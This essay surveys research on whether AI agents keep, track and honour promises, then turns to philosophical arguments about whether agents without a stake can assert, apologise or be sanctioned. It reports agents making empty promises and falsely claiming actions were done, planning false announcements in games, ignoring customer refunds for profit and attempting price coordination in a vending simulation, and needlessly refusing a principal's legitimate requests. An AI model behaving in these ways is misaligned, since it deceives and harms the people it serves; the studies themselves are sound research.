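But the ledger made unauthorised release more common. When Bob says not to book Maple, a model without a release rule may mark the promise as released. When the agenda is final, the promise is already closed in the model's record, so the model no longer has to weigh Bob's message against Alice's request. The models recorded a message from someone without standing as a release in 42% to 85% of runs. After subtracting promises that a model would have dropped anyway, the rate of unauthorised release rose from 9% to 67% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 11% to 55% in Gemma.

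Giving the models the policy as well as the ledger corrected many of these errors. Qwen3.8-27B then recorded a false release in 1% of runs and gpt-6-luna in none, though Qwen3.5-9B still did so in 46% and Llama in 68%. With both, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes entirely correctly, including telling the creditor when it should, compared with 49% with the policy alone and 43% with the ledger alone. The other four models scored 4 to 10 percentage points higher with both than with the policy alone, which is within the margin of error.

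These results partly answer the worry that a model with an outside record deserves no credit for keeping score. Here the model decided what to write, and the ledger contained its mistakes as well as its successes. But the test was simple, because each episode had only one important promise, which the researchers had already entered in the ledger.

### When writing things down makes matters worse

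Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conversations in which a user sets rules for formatting answers, such as a word limit or bullet points, and later changes or withdraws some of them. In ordinary chat, the model followed 79% of the rules in force and obeyed withdrawn rules 11% of the time. When instructed to write out the current rules before each answer, it followed 59% of the rules in force and obeyed withdrawn ones 16% of the time. The share of conversations without a mistake fell from 28% to 9%. The model's written list was exactly right on 0.3% of turns. It left rules out, invented others, and never listed a rule as withdrawn.

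Part of the conflict disappears because Wei and colleagues tested the same model, Llama, and it gained the least from a ledger. With the ledger, Llama recorded 97% of valid releases but still carried out 24% of the cancelled promises, compared with 32% without it.

Keeping track was also much easier in the office test, where the model had one promise to follow and recorded a change by choosing from four statuses. In *StateWise*, it had to write out the whole list again at every turn, with up to three rules in force and every withdrawn rule marked as withdrawn. An error at any turn could affect the next answer.

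The content of the record may matter too. Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model a perfect list that included the withdrawn rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them. The model obeyed withdrawn rules 33% of the time, compared with 8% when the list contained only the rules in force. Mentioning a rule, even to forbid it, seems to have prompted this model to follow it. Wei and colleagues' ledger also keeps released promises visible, yet most of their models coped with this. Researchers would need to run the other models on the formatting rules to find out whether the model or the task explains the difference.

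Varshney and Yadav trained Llama on correct lists and on its own successful answers until its list was exactly right on 92% of turns. But it then followed withdrawn rules 26% of the time, more than twice as often as before training. The rate fell only when they added a stage that contrasted pairs of the model's own answers, one that followed a withdrawn rule and one that did not. After 59 small adjustments of this kind, the rate was 4%, though it was 9% on a test that included unfamiliar kinds of rule.

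A model can therefore write down the score correctly and still not act on it. Brandom ties acknowledging a practical commitment to reliably acting on it. By that standard, the model with the accurate list acknowledged the changes only in words.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Some promises fail before anyone has a chance to cancel them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a reminder tomorrow morning to pay the rent, and the chatbot agrees. If the chatbot runs only when the user writes to it, it has no way to send the reminder. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an empty commitment. The agent says it will do something after its current turn ends, but neither its tools nor the program that runs it gives it any way to do so. Anyone who knows how the agent is set up can spot an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it, without waiting to see whether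 the agent follows through.

A promise can be empty because the agent lacks the means to keep it ("I'll email you" without an email tool), because the agent won't be running at the right time, or because it speaks for someone it can't instruct ("a colleague will call you back"). Tang and colleagues also counted two related failures. In one, the agent says it has set a reminder when it has done nothing. In the other, it promises a reminder and has a tool to set one, but never uses the tool.

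The study tested four open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 293 requests of this sort. It used five set-ups, and each of the last three added one ability to the basic tools. The models could see their tools, but nobody told them whether they would run again or remember anything.

| Set-up | What the agent has | Replies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic | Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
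| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus reminders and scheduled tasks | 14.8% |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes that last between conversations | 28.8% |
| Delegation | Basic tools, plus a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

In the bare set-up, 37.2% of replies contained an empty promise and 8.7% falsely reported that something had been done. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of cases there and did not falsely report an action in any set-up. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. With a scheduler, it often asked for details before acting, and it set up the requested action in 34.8% of cases.

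The 45.9% figure depends heavily on the choice of requests. The researchers wrote about half of them from templates because such requests are rare in the public chat logs they searched. Models failed on 26.2% of the requests adapted from commands to voice assistants. The automatic checker also raised false alarms, but Tang and colleagues calculate that the overall rate would still be at least 31.5% without them. GPT-6.1 Sol judged every model, including itself, but its lead is too large for a modest bias to explain.

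The researchers tried three remedies on the open-weight models: giving the model the facts about when it runs and what it remembers, firmly instructing it to use the right tool or decline, and having the checker inspect each reply and the model rewrite any that failed. A possible side effect is needless refusal, when an agent declines something it could have done. The table gives changes in percentage points.

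| Remedy | Failures, bare set-up | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give firm instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

In the bare set-up a refusal is never needless, because the agent can't do any of these things. In the memory set-up, checking and rewriting raised needless refusals by 5 points. The failure rate also doesn't show whether the reminder gets set. The rewritten reply no longer misleads the user, but the checker doesn't set the reminder, so a user whose agent had a scheduler still has to remember the rent.

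An empty promise still leaves the user with a claim on someone. In Brandom's terms, the speaker has undertaken a commitment without being entitled to, like someone who sells a ticket for a seat that doesn't exist. Tang and colleagues define emptiness by what the agent can do, which is sensible for testing software. But if the company that runs the chatbot is the one that owes the user, it may be able to keep a promise the agent can't, for example by having an employee call the customer.

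### Breaking a promise for gain

Agents also break promises that they remember and could keep. Economists study the temptation with games such as the diner's dilemma. Five diners agree to split a bill equally. The cheap dish is worth $5 to the person eating it and costs $2, and the expensive dish is worth $10 and costs $8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out $3 ahead. A diner who switches to the expensive dish raises the bill to $16 and comes out ahead by

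10 − 16/5 = $6.80

while the others fall to $1.80. It therefore pays to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one. But if everyone does so, each diner is only $2 ahead.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games of this kind. The models went back on their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without hurting the group, but only 38.4% of those to gain at its expense. In most models, the reasoning rarely mentioned that the choice went back on an announcement. This is weak evidence that the models overlooked it, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning.

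These announcements were also probably not promises. The researchers chose them, told each model what it had supposedly said, and instructed it to maximise its payout. No other player had accepted the announcement or agreed to anything in return. Announcing a dish is more like Ann telling colleagues that she plans to reorganise her files, which she is free to change her mind about, than like her promising Ben a report. In Zhu and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, by contrast, a commitment arose only when the two agents' plans matched.

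A later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed one of these weaknesses by letting the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, with no human players. In each round the agents made a private plan, took turns announcing an action, and then chose what to do. The rate of broken announcements depended more on the game than on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in a game that rewards everyone for matching effort, but broke 61.9% in one where somebody has to volunteer to accept a lower payoff. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%.

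In the conditions where agents broke their word most often, they had already included more than 90% of the breaches in their private plans, so they had not lost track of what they said. To plan a false announcement, an agent must expect others to rely on it, which takes some skill at scorekeeping. Broken announcements weren't always selfish. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one, and did better than groups of GPT agents as a result.

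Shi and colleagues also mixed the models, and a lone Llama agent did badly. Among four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 a round while they averaged $2.62. The researchers suggest that Llama treats announcements as binding, so it orders the cheap dish when the others announce it, while Claude and GPT treat announcements as non-binding. But Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish when the other Llama agents had announced the expensive one. A simpler explanation is that Llama nearly always orders the cheap dish in this game, whatever the others announce.

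The agents did keep track of one another's reliability, rating their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5 after every round. When Claude and GPT played together, they at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it, and their trust had risen from about 1.3 to 4, although nobody was any better off. They had distinguished honesty from cooperation, much as Cara can hold Ann to a commitment without expecting her to keep it.

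Agents come closer to making real promises when they can negotiate freely. According to Vending Times, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 made the most money on average and broke eleven agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. The models also tried to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. If the count of broken agreements includes ones like this, it is a poor measure of wrongdoing, because price-fixing agreements are generally not legally binding and customers benefit when a competitor breaks one.

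The customers' own claims are a clearer case. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six runs, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. It had noticed the requests and left them unanswered. (Whether an agent needs something to lose before it can be bound at all is a further question.)

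### Acting for one party among several

An agent that negotiates for someone has to treat that person differently from the other party. Li and Shi (2026) tested this in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* with an agent that represents one person, the principal, while talking to a counterparty with different interests. In one example, the agent is selling a car for $15,000, and the owner has privately told it that she wants at least $12,000. The buyer says "take $11,500 or I walk", and the agent gives in. It treats pressure from the buyer as if it could change the owner's instructions, a mistake much like obeying Bob.

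Of the thirteen models tested, nine had conversations that judges found harmful no more than about 20% of the time. Three others, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, caused harm in 53.6% to 75.3% of conversations, but mostly by refusing requests the principal was entitled to make, such as for a summary of her own notes. The remaining model fell in between. Instructions to treat the counterparty as an unverifiable stranger helped some of the nine but not the three. They also led the agent to mistake its principal for the stranger. In twelve cases designed to provoke this mistake, the agent refused the principal nine times. Labeling each message with the person the agent was addressing reduced this to three.

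Every method Li and Shi tried reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other. They see a similar trade-off in Anthropic's account of two Claude models. Training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8, which didn't have this training, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

Agents may also fail to follow their owner's updated instructions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain for their owners, some of whom tighten the limits partway through. It reports that 13% of the agreements reached after such a change met the old limit but not the new one. A simple rule-based program represented its owner faithfully in 92% of all scenarios, compared with 75% for the best language model.

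An agent's loyalty to its principal doesn't give the principal standing to release the agent from a promise made to someone else. Suppose the agent selling the car promises the buyer, with the owner's approval, to hold it until Friday. If the owner receives a better offer on Thursday and tells the agent to sell, a loyal agent might obey at once, but the owner can't cancel the promise, because it was made to the buyer. Li and Shi didn't measure whether agents broke their word to the other side. An agent trained only to avoid the failures they did measure might learn to treat the principal's latest instruction as decisive, even when someone else has to agree.

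### What reasoning improves and what needs a rule

The best evidence on reasoning comes from running the same model with and without it. When Wei and colleagues let models reason before acting, override fell from 67% to 33% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 9% in Gemma. But without the policy, unauthorised release rose from 9% to 23% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 11% to 46% in Gemma, after subtracting promises the models would have dropped anyway. The models got better at tracking that a promise had been cancelled, but also became more likely to act on the cancellation regardless of who made it. With the policy, reasoning made them more accurate overall and much less likely to revive a cancelled promise because a bystander said so, a mistake that fell from 89% to 19% in Qwen3.5-9B.

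The evidence on size is weaker. Qwen3.8-27B overrode far less than Qwen3.5-9B, but the two come from different releases and ran at different numerical precision. In Li and Shi's test, Qwen3-32B caused harm in 16.5% of conversations and the similarly sized Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%, so training evidently matters a lot. Stronger models do seem better at tracking what has happened and what they can do. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never carried out a cancelled promise and rarely made an empty one.

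Neither reasoning nor larger size reliably enabled the models to identify who may cancel a promise or request, partly because the answer isn't in the conversation. A model could be expected to know that the person who receives a promise may cancel it, because that norm is common to most human societies. But whether a manager may cancel a junior colleague's request depends on the firm. A model can't work that out by reasoning about the conversation, so someone has to tell it, as they would tell a new employee.

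A rule also burdens the creditor with questions, and these experiments don't measure that burden. With the policy in place, gpt-6.1-sol checked with the creditor after 98% of messages from people without standing. That is reasonable for one room booking, but an assistant that has made Alice thirty promises may send her many questions. She may then prefer to name a few people who can decide for her, and the assistant would have to keep track of them too.

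## Whether an agent with nothing at stake can take part in norms

A shopkeeper who ignored refund requests to save money, as Claude Opus 5 did in the vending-machine test, would still owe the refunds. But a shopkeeper has an income, a reputation and a conscience. Several philosophers think that a speaker with nothing like these to lose cannot make promises, or even assertions, though they don't all have the same kind of loss in mind.

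### Four kinds of stake

A stake is something an agent can itself gain or lose by keeping or breaking its commitments. People who ask whether an AI agent has one may mean any of these:

1. Welfare. Things can go well or badly for the agent, so a loss can harm it.
2. Concern for its standing. The agent cares what others think of it, whether or not their bad opinion would harm it.
3. A functional cost. The agent loses trust, reward or permissions and behaves differently as a result, though the loss may not be bad for it.
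4. Somebody else's loss. The operator pays, as Air Canada did for its chatbot's mistake. Strictly speaking, the stake is then the operator's.

An agent can have one of these without the others. A newborn baby has welfare but no concern for its reputation. A spam filter changes when users correct it, but nobody thinks the corrections hurt it or that it cares about them.

### The thermometer that recalibrates itself

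Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that others must be able to sanction it. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, fails the first requirement. A model that developers have trained further to give correct or well-supported answers may meet it, but fails the second. Williams and Bayne set out the reasoning about sanctions in *Chatting with Bots*:

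1. Assertion is a practice governed by norms, and only speakers whom others can sanction take part in it.
2. Others can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
3. Losing credibility is bad only for something with interests, which probably has to be conscious or to care about some properties of itself or its environment.
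4. There is little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.
5. So current chatbots cannot make assertions.

Chatbots may well satisfy the first two conditions in step 2, since users notice how reliable a chatbot is and human ratings shape its answers. Butlin and Viebahn defend the third condition by imagining a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people press a button enough times to report wrong readings. People track the thermometer's credibility and this affects what it does, but pressing the button doesn't seem to punish it, and its readings don't seem to be assertions. Butlin and Viebahn therefore require welfare or some kind of concern, not just a functional disadvantage.

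Williams and Bayne point out that the thermometer also can't defend or explain a reading, and that it has no separate ways of speaking for questions, warnings and jokes. They think that if it had these abilities, it would be less obvious that it wasn't asserting anything. A fairer test of the third condition would compare two speakers with the same abilities, only one of whom minds losing credibility.

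Suppose Ann is retiring tomorrow and no longer cares what her colleagues think. She still makes an assertion when she says that the report went out on Monday. Butlin and Viebahn can fairly reply that their condition concerns the capacity to be sanctioned, which Ann still has. But then whether a speaker meets the condition depends on what kind of being she is, not on what she risks by making a particular claim.

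The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives a more practical reason for wanting speakers to risk something. If people stake some reputation on the claims they publicly assert, the public can track how reliable they are. This requires a speaker to keep the same name long enough to build up a record, but not to suffer when the record gets worse. For example, readers benefit from knowing that a guidebook has lost its reputation, even though the guidebook can't suffer.

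### Respect for the hearer

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from what speakers owe their hearers. He calls it discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. His argument runs as follows:

1. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when a conversation goes as it should.
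2. That ability requires cooperation, and so discursive respect.
3. If one party to a cooperative conversation has discursive respect for the other, the other owes it in return.
4. People do not owe discursive respect to language models.
5. So language models have no discursive respect for people, and cannot make assertions.

Someone who walks away while a colleague is mid-sentence owes the colleague an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing. Almotahari suggests that the difference lies in vulnerability, because disrespect can make a person "feel small" and, if it persists, do real harm. His argument therefore makes cooperation depend on a specific kind of welfare, and he accepts that a model that could suffer this harm would be capable of cooperating. Some people do feel they should be polite to chatbots, which he compares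 with players' discomfort about hurting virtual animals.

The weak point is step 3, which Almotahari bases on fairness. If Ben restricts what he says for Ann's benefit and she does nothing similar for him, she is taking advantage of him. But if a model loses nothing by restricting what it says, a user who does nothing similar in return isn't taking advantage of it. People could then owe the model nothing even if it gave their goals the right weight. Almotahari himself allows that an adult can respect a small child's goals in a conversation without being owed the same, because the arrangement isn't unfair. He treats such conversations as a different kind, partly because nobody expects a toddler to hint at things in the usual way. Users do expect a chatbot to give and take hints, so he needs another reason for excluding it.

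Almotahari's further conclusion casts doubt even on whether a model could keep score. Following the philosopher Michael Dummett, he compares truth with winning at chess. A person who can sort final positions into wins and losses, but doesn't know that players try to win, has not understood winning. Similarly, understanding truth involves knowing how to aim at it when making assertions, and Almotahari thinks that aiming at truth is a way of showing discursive respect. A violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play a sonata, because she will be able to play it once the hand heals. A model would have to gain a vulnerability that calls for respect, so Almotahari infers that it lacks the knowledge as well as the ability. It would then not understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, and could hardly judge whether Cara's remark about the server log counts against Ann's claim.

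The comparison with chess doesn't support this conclusion. A chess program chooses its moves according to whether they help it win, and does so better than any human player, even though defeat cannot hurt it. Almotahari could deny that the program understands winning, but he would then have to explain what the capacity to be hurt by defeat adds to the ability to pick moves that avoid it.

He describes his claim that models lack respect as his version of a remark by the philosopher John Haugeland: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Haugeland's remark is about concern, though, and something can care about an outcome without being open to harm. Made into an argument about norms, it would go like this:

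1. Only something that cares about getting things right can take part in norms.
2. Computers care about nothing.
3. So computers cannot take part in norms.

The first step can't require people to care on every occasion, since careless people who break promises still owe what they promised. It is more plausible as a claim about someone who never cares whether anything they say is right. Even then, an agent could care without having a stake of its own, for example if it cared whether the client got the report but was indifferent to its own reputation. The second step depends on what caring is. Researchers can look for it in an agent's behaviour if it means checking claims, correcting them and giving up other advantages to get them right, but if it requires feeling, there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

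### Saying sorry

Apologies seem to demand more of a speaker than assertions do. In an example from *Chatbot apologies* by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, a user opened a chat with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer the other day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, asked what the topic had been, and added that the user's trust was important to it. The philosophers' case against such apologies has four steps:

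1. An apology repairs a relationship by expressing a change of heart and committing the speaker to do better.
2. Only something with beliefs and intentions, which can make plans and sustain a relationship, can do this.
3. Chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, and even if they did, they could not make such plans or sustain such relationships.
4. So chatbots offer at most rote apologies, like a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold.

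Magnus and colleagues compare these outputs with the "categorical apology", an ideal that the philosopher Nick Smith describes by twelve typical features. For example, the speaker accepts responsibility, feels sorrow or guilt, and later resists temptations to repeat the offense. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that something can fall short of this ideal and still be an apology, so they add the argument about agency. According to that argument, the speaker must have concern and a future in which to act on it, but nobody has to be able to punish the speaker.

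Copilot apologised for an answer it couldn't identify, and Magnus and colleagues note that chatbots tend to apologise whether or not a complaint has any basis. In scorekeeping terms, the chatbot acknowledges a breach before checking that there was one. They also hold that a chatbot's improvement after apologising doesn't show that the apology expressed a decision. This is right when the improvement has some other cause. But an agent might apologise for a wrong delivery date, write a note to check the tracking page in future, and next week read the note and check. The apology is then a large part of why the agent improved, whatever the agent felt.

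Magnus and colleagues allow that a better chatbot could credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, match its expressions of remorse to the harm, and refuse to apologise when it has done nothing wrong. They think it would still lack remorse. Users could still learn something from its apologies, whereas they can't learn anything from the bank's recording. However, an agent without money could not repay the $130.

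### Penalties that only change a status

Brandom's theory offers the main resource for people who reject a stake requirement. Maroldi (2015), in *Making Normativity Explicit*, reports the standard criticism of Brandom, that explaining commitments through sanctions reduces norms to habits instilled by punishment. In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom answers that sanctions come in two kinds. In his example, a community requires anyone who enters a certain hut to show a leaf from a particular tree. Beating offenders with sticks is an external sanction, because one can describe a beating without mentioning any norm. Barring them from the weekly festival is an internal sanction, because the penalty is itself a change in what they are entitled to do.

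This suggests an argument on the other side:

1. Others can hold a speaker to a norm if they can sanction breaches of it.
2. An internal sanction only has to change the speaker's normative statuses.
3. A status can change without harming anyone.
4. So others can hold a speaker to a norm even if nothing can harm it.

Suppose an agent falsely tells Ben and Cara that a report went out. They decide to stop accepting its claims about deliveries without a receipt. The agent has lost its default entitlement to such claims, but it doesn't mind. Ben and Cara have still sanctioned it by Brandom's definition, because an internal sanction doesn't require the agent to mind. People can be indifferent to penalties too. A woman who hates driving may not mind losing her licence, but she still breaks the law if she drives without it.

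However, Ben and Cara could treat the server log in much the same way. Once they learn that it misses everything sent through the client's portal, they may refuse to rely on it without a second source, and nobody would call that punishment. Defenders of the argument therefore have to distinguish taking away a speaker's authority from ceasing to trust an instrument.

According to Maroldi, internal sanctions affect only creatures that are sensitive to norms. The log keeps printing the same lines after it is sanctioned. An agent might attach a receipt to its next claim, admit that it has none, or object that it had only repeated what Dev said and ask for its standing back. Each response would treat the loss of standing as affecting what the agent may say. On this view, taking part in norms depends on the ability to respond to a change of status, which an agent can have without welfare or concern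 for its reputation. An agent that carried on as before, and could do nothing else, would be no different from the log.

Internal sanctions also revive MacFarlane's threat of circularity, because people can apply a sanction wrongly, and correcting them may take another sanction. In Maroldi's account of the criticism, the chain would have to end in external sanctions such as the sticks, which brings back the complaint about habits. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* counts this chapter among the most unsatisfactory parts of the book. *Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019) defends Brandom against a related objection by Anandi Hattiangadi, arguing that a correct understanding of sanctions helps distinguish norms in a practice from merely regular behaviour.

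Even if the chain has to end in something external, it need not end in pain. The sticks work because they hurt, but a guard at the festival gate can keep an offender out even if the offender doesn't mind. An operator can likewise cut off an agent's access to the email system. But a gate also keeps out sheep, so stopping an agent from doing something doesn't show that the agent takes part in the norm being enforced.

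Other opponents of a stake requirement think that philosophers have simply generalised from humans. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) predict that current theories of assertion and of following norms will prove parochial for this reason. They don't develop a replacement, partly because one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category. Williams and Bayne think the prospects for a replacement are poor, because somebody would have to produce one and then show that it was better than the existing theories.

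### A referee and a trustee

A referee seems to apply norms without having a stake in the outcome. She keeps score, tracks what each player may do and penalises breaches, but she doesn't play and has nothing to gain from either team's winning. Spectators would object if she had. An agent that kept a record for Ben and Cara could be useful because it too would have no stake in which of them was right about the deadline.

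But the referee does have a stake in her own work. The league can suspend her for bad decisions, and she probably minds what other referees think of her. Electronic line-calling in tennis has no such stake and still makes good calls, but when it breaks down, the organisers have to explain what went wrong. Part of the referee's job therefore requires no stake, though this doesn't show that something without a stake can be answerable for doing the job badly. Conversation also differs from football because, in Brandom's account, every scorekeeper is also a player. An agent that tells the manager what Ann is committed to has made a claim of its own.

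A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit and ordinarily may not profit from it. Like Brandom's civil servant, she has duties whether or not she gains anything by performing them. This is a good answer to the view that an obligation must serve the interests of the person who has it. Companies can also legally act as trustees, although they have no feelings.

The comparison with a trustee works less well for what happens after a breach. A court can remove her or order her to replace lost money, and the ban on profiting exists because she has interests that could tempt her. A trust company has assets, and managers and owners who mind losing them. An AI agent in charge of a client's savings has no assets unless somebody provides them. But a bankrupt trustee still owes what she has lost, so being unable to pay doesn't cancel a duty. In practice, the client needs somebody who can put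 things right, and an operator can do that even if the agent has no stake.

The operator's financial stake doesn't give the agent better grounds for its claims. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) accepts that an AI system's outputs can serve as justifications only where someone takes responsibility for them, but treats responsibility and grounds as separate requirements. If a company promises compensation for every false delivery report, customers know whom to ask for money, but the agent may still be guessing. An agent that has a receipt has good evidence even if the company disclaims all responsibility. The operator's stake also affects the agent only indirectly, through what the operator does after paying.

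### Training as punishment

The operator can retrain the model. Retraining resembles punishment because it makes some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. Butlin and Viebahn accept that human ratings can make a model sensitive to people's judgements of its credibility. But whether retraining is a sanction depends on more than its effect on later behaviour, as the thermometer example shows.

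When an agent misleads a manager, that manager is usually not one of the people who rate its answers. This isn't decisive by itself, since a judge who sentences a thief isn't the victim either. But the judge responds to something the thief did to someone, while raters mostly judge sample answers that have misled nobody, without finding that the model has broken any commitment.

It is also unclear who receives the penalty. The agent may run on the same weights for the rest of the year while the company uses the manager's complaint to train a successor. If a firm responded to Ann's false report by training its next recruits more carefully, it would learn from the mistake without punishing Ann.

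Training also gives the model no chance to answer a challenge. Ann can answer Cara's challenge by showing a receipt, but a model can't stop its weights from being adjusted by pointing out that the rater misread the log. For these reasons, training is closer to upbringing than to punishment. It may give an agent the sensitivity to norms that internal sanctions presuppose, but it doesn't hold the agent to a particular commitment.

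### An agent with a record

A company could design something closer to a sanction. Suppose it gives an agent a fixed name, a lasting memory and a public record of the commitments it has kept and broken. If a manager complains that the agent made a false delivery report, the agent can dispute the complaint. If it loses, it needs approval to email clients until it has made twenty accurate reports with receipts.

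This penalty responds to a particular breach and begins with a complaint from the person the agent misled. It falls on the agent that made the report, and that agent has a chance to answer. It is mostly an internal sanction, backed by the company's control of the email system. People who follow Brandom would have little reason left to deny that others can hold such an agent to its word. Butlin and Viebahn would still have a reason, because losing its permission might not be bad for the agent, just as recalibration is not bad for the thermometer.

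They might have to reconsider if the agent gave up quick gains to protect its record and repaired damage that nobody else had noticed. Someone who defines caring by its role would say that this agent cared about its standing. Butlin and Viebahn don't say what having interests consists in, and they allow that caring about some properties of oneself might be enough, so their argument doesn't rule this out.

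The agent's identity is a harder problem. Its operator can restart it under a new name, so that people don't connect it with its old record. The operator can also run a thousand copies at once. If one copy breaks a promise, people have good reason to trust the others less, because they run on the same weights. But the other 999 have broken nothing, and taking away their permissions would be unfair if they can be treated unfairly at all. This difficulty matters to people who want to hold a particular agent responsible, but not to those who use the record only to judge reliability.

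A stake may also make an agent behave worse. An agent that works to protect its permissions has a reason to hide mistakes, as employees sometimes do when they fear for their jobs. The company would need to penalise hidden mistakes much more heavily than reported ones.

### What would count as evidence

The two sides would look for different things in an agent like this one.

| Position | What would count in the agent's favour | What would not be enough |
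|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | Signs that it is conscious, or cares about some properties of itself or its environment | Accurate answers that improve after correction |
| Almotahari | Signs that disrespect can harm it | Reliability, which a clock can also have |
| Magnus and colleagues | Beliefs and intentions, with the ability to make plans and sustain relationships | Better performance after an apology |
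| Followers of Brandom | Treating a change in its status as a reason to speak or act differently | Obedience only when a penalty follows |

The last row is the easiest to test. Cara could tell an agent that, because of its false report, it may no longer make claims about deliveries without a receipt. In half of the trials, the agent would lose a permission if it ignored her, and in the other half it would lose nothing. Researchers would also vary whether the report had really been false. An agent that complied only when it risked losing the permission would be responding to the possible loss. One that complied in both conditions, but objected when Cara was mistaken about the report, would be responding to her reason. The message should come from Cara and not from the operator, because developers train models to follow operators' instructions. Opus 5's reasoning about refunds looks more like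 a response to a possible loss, though one run of a business simulation is very limited evidence.

Neither result would show whether anything can harm the agent. Asking the agent wouldn't help much, because a model trained on human writing can say that losing a client's trust hurts, whether or not anything hurts it.
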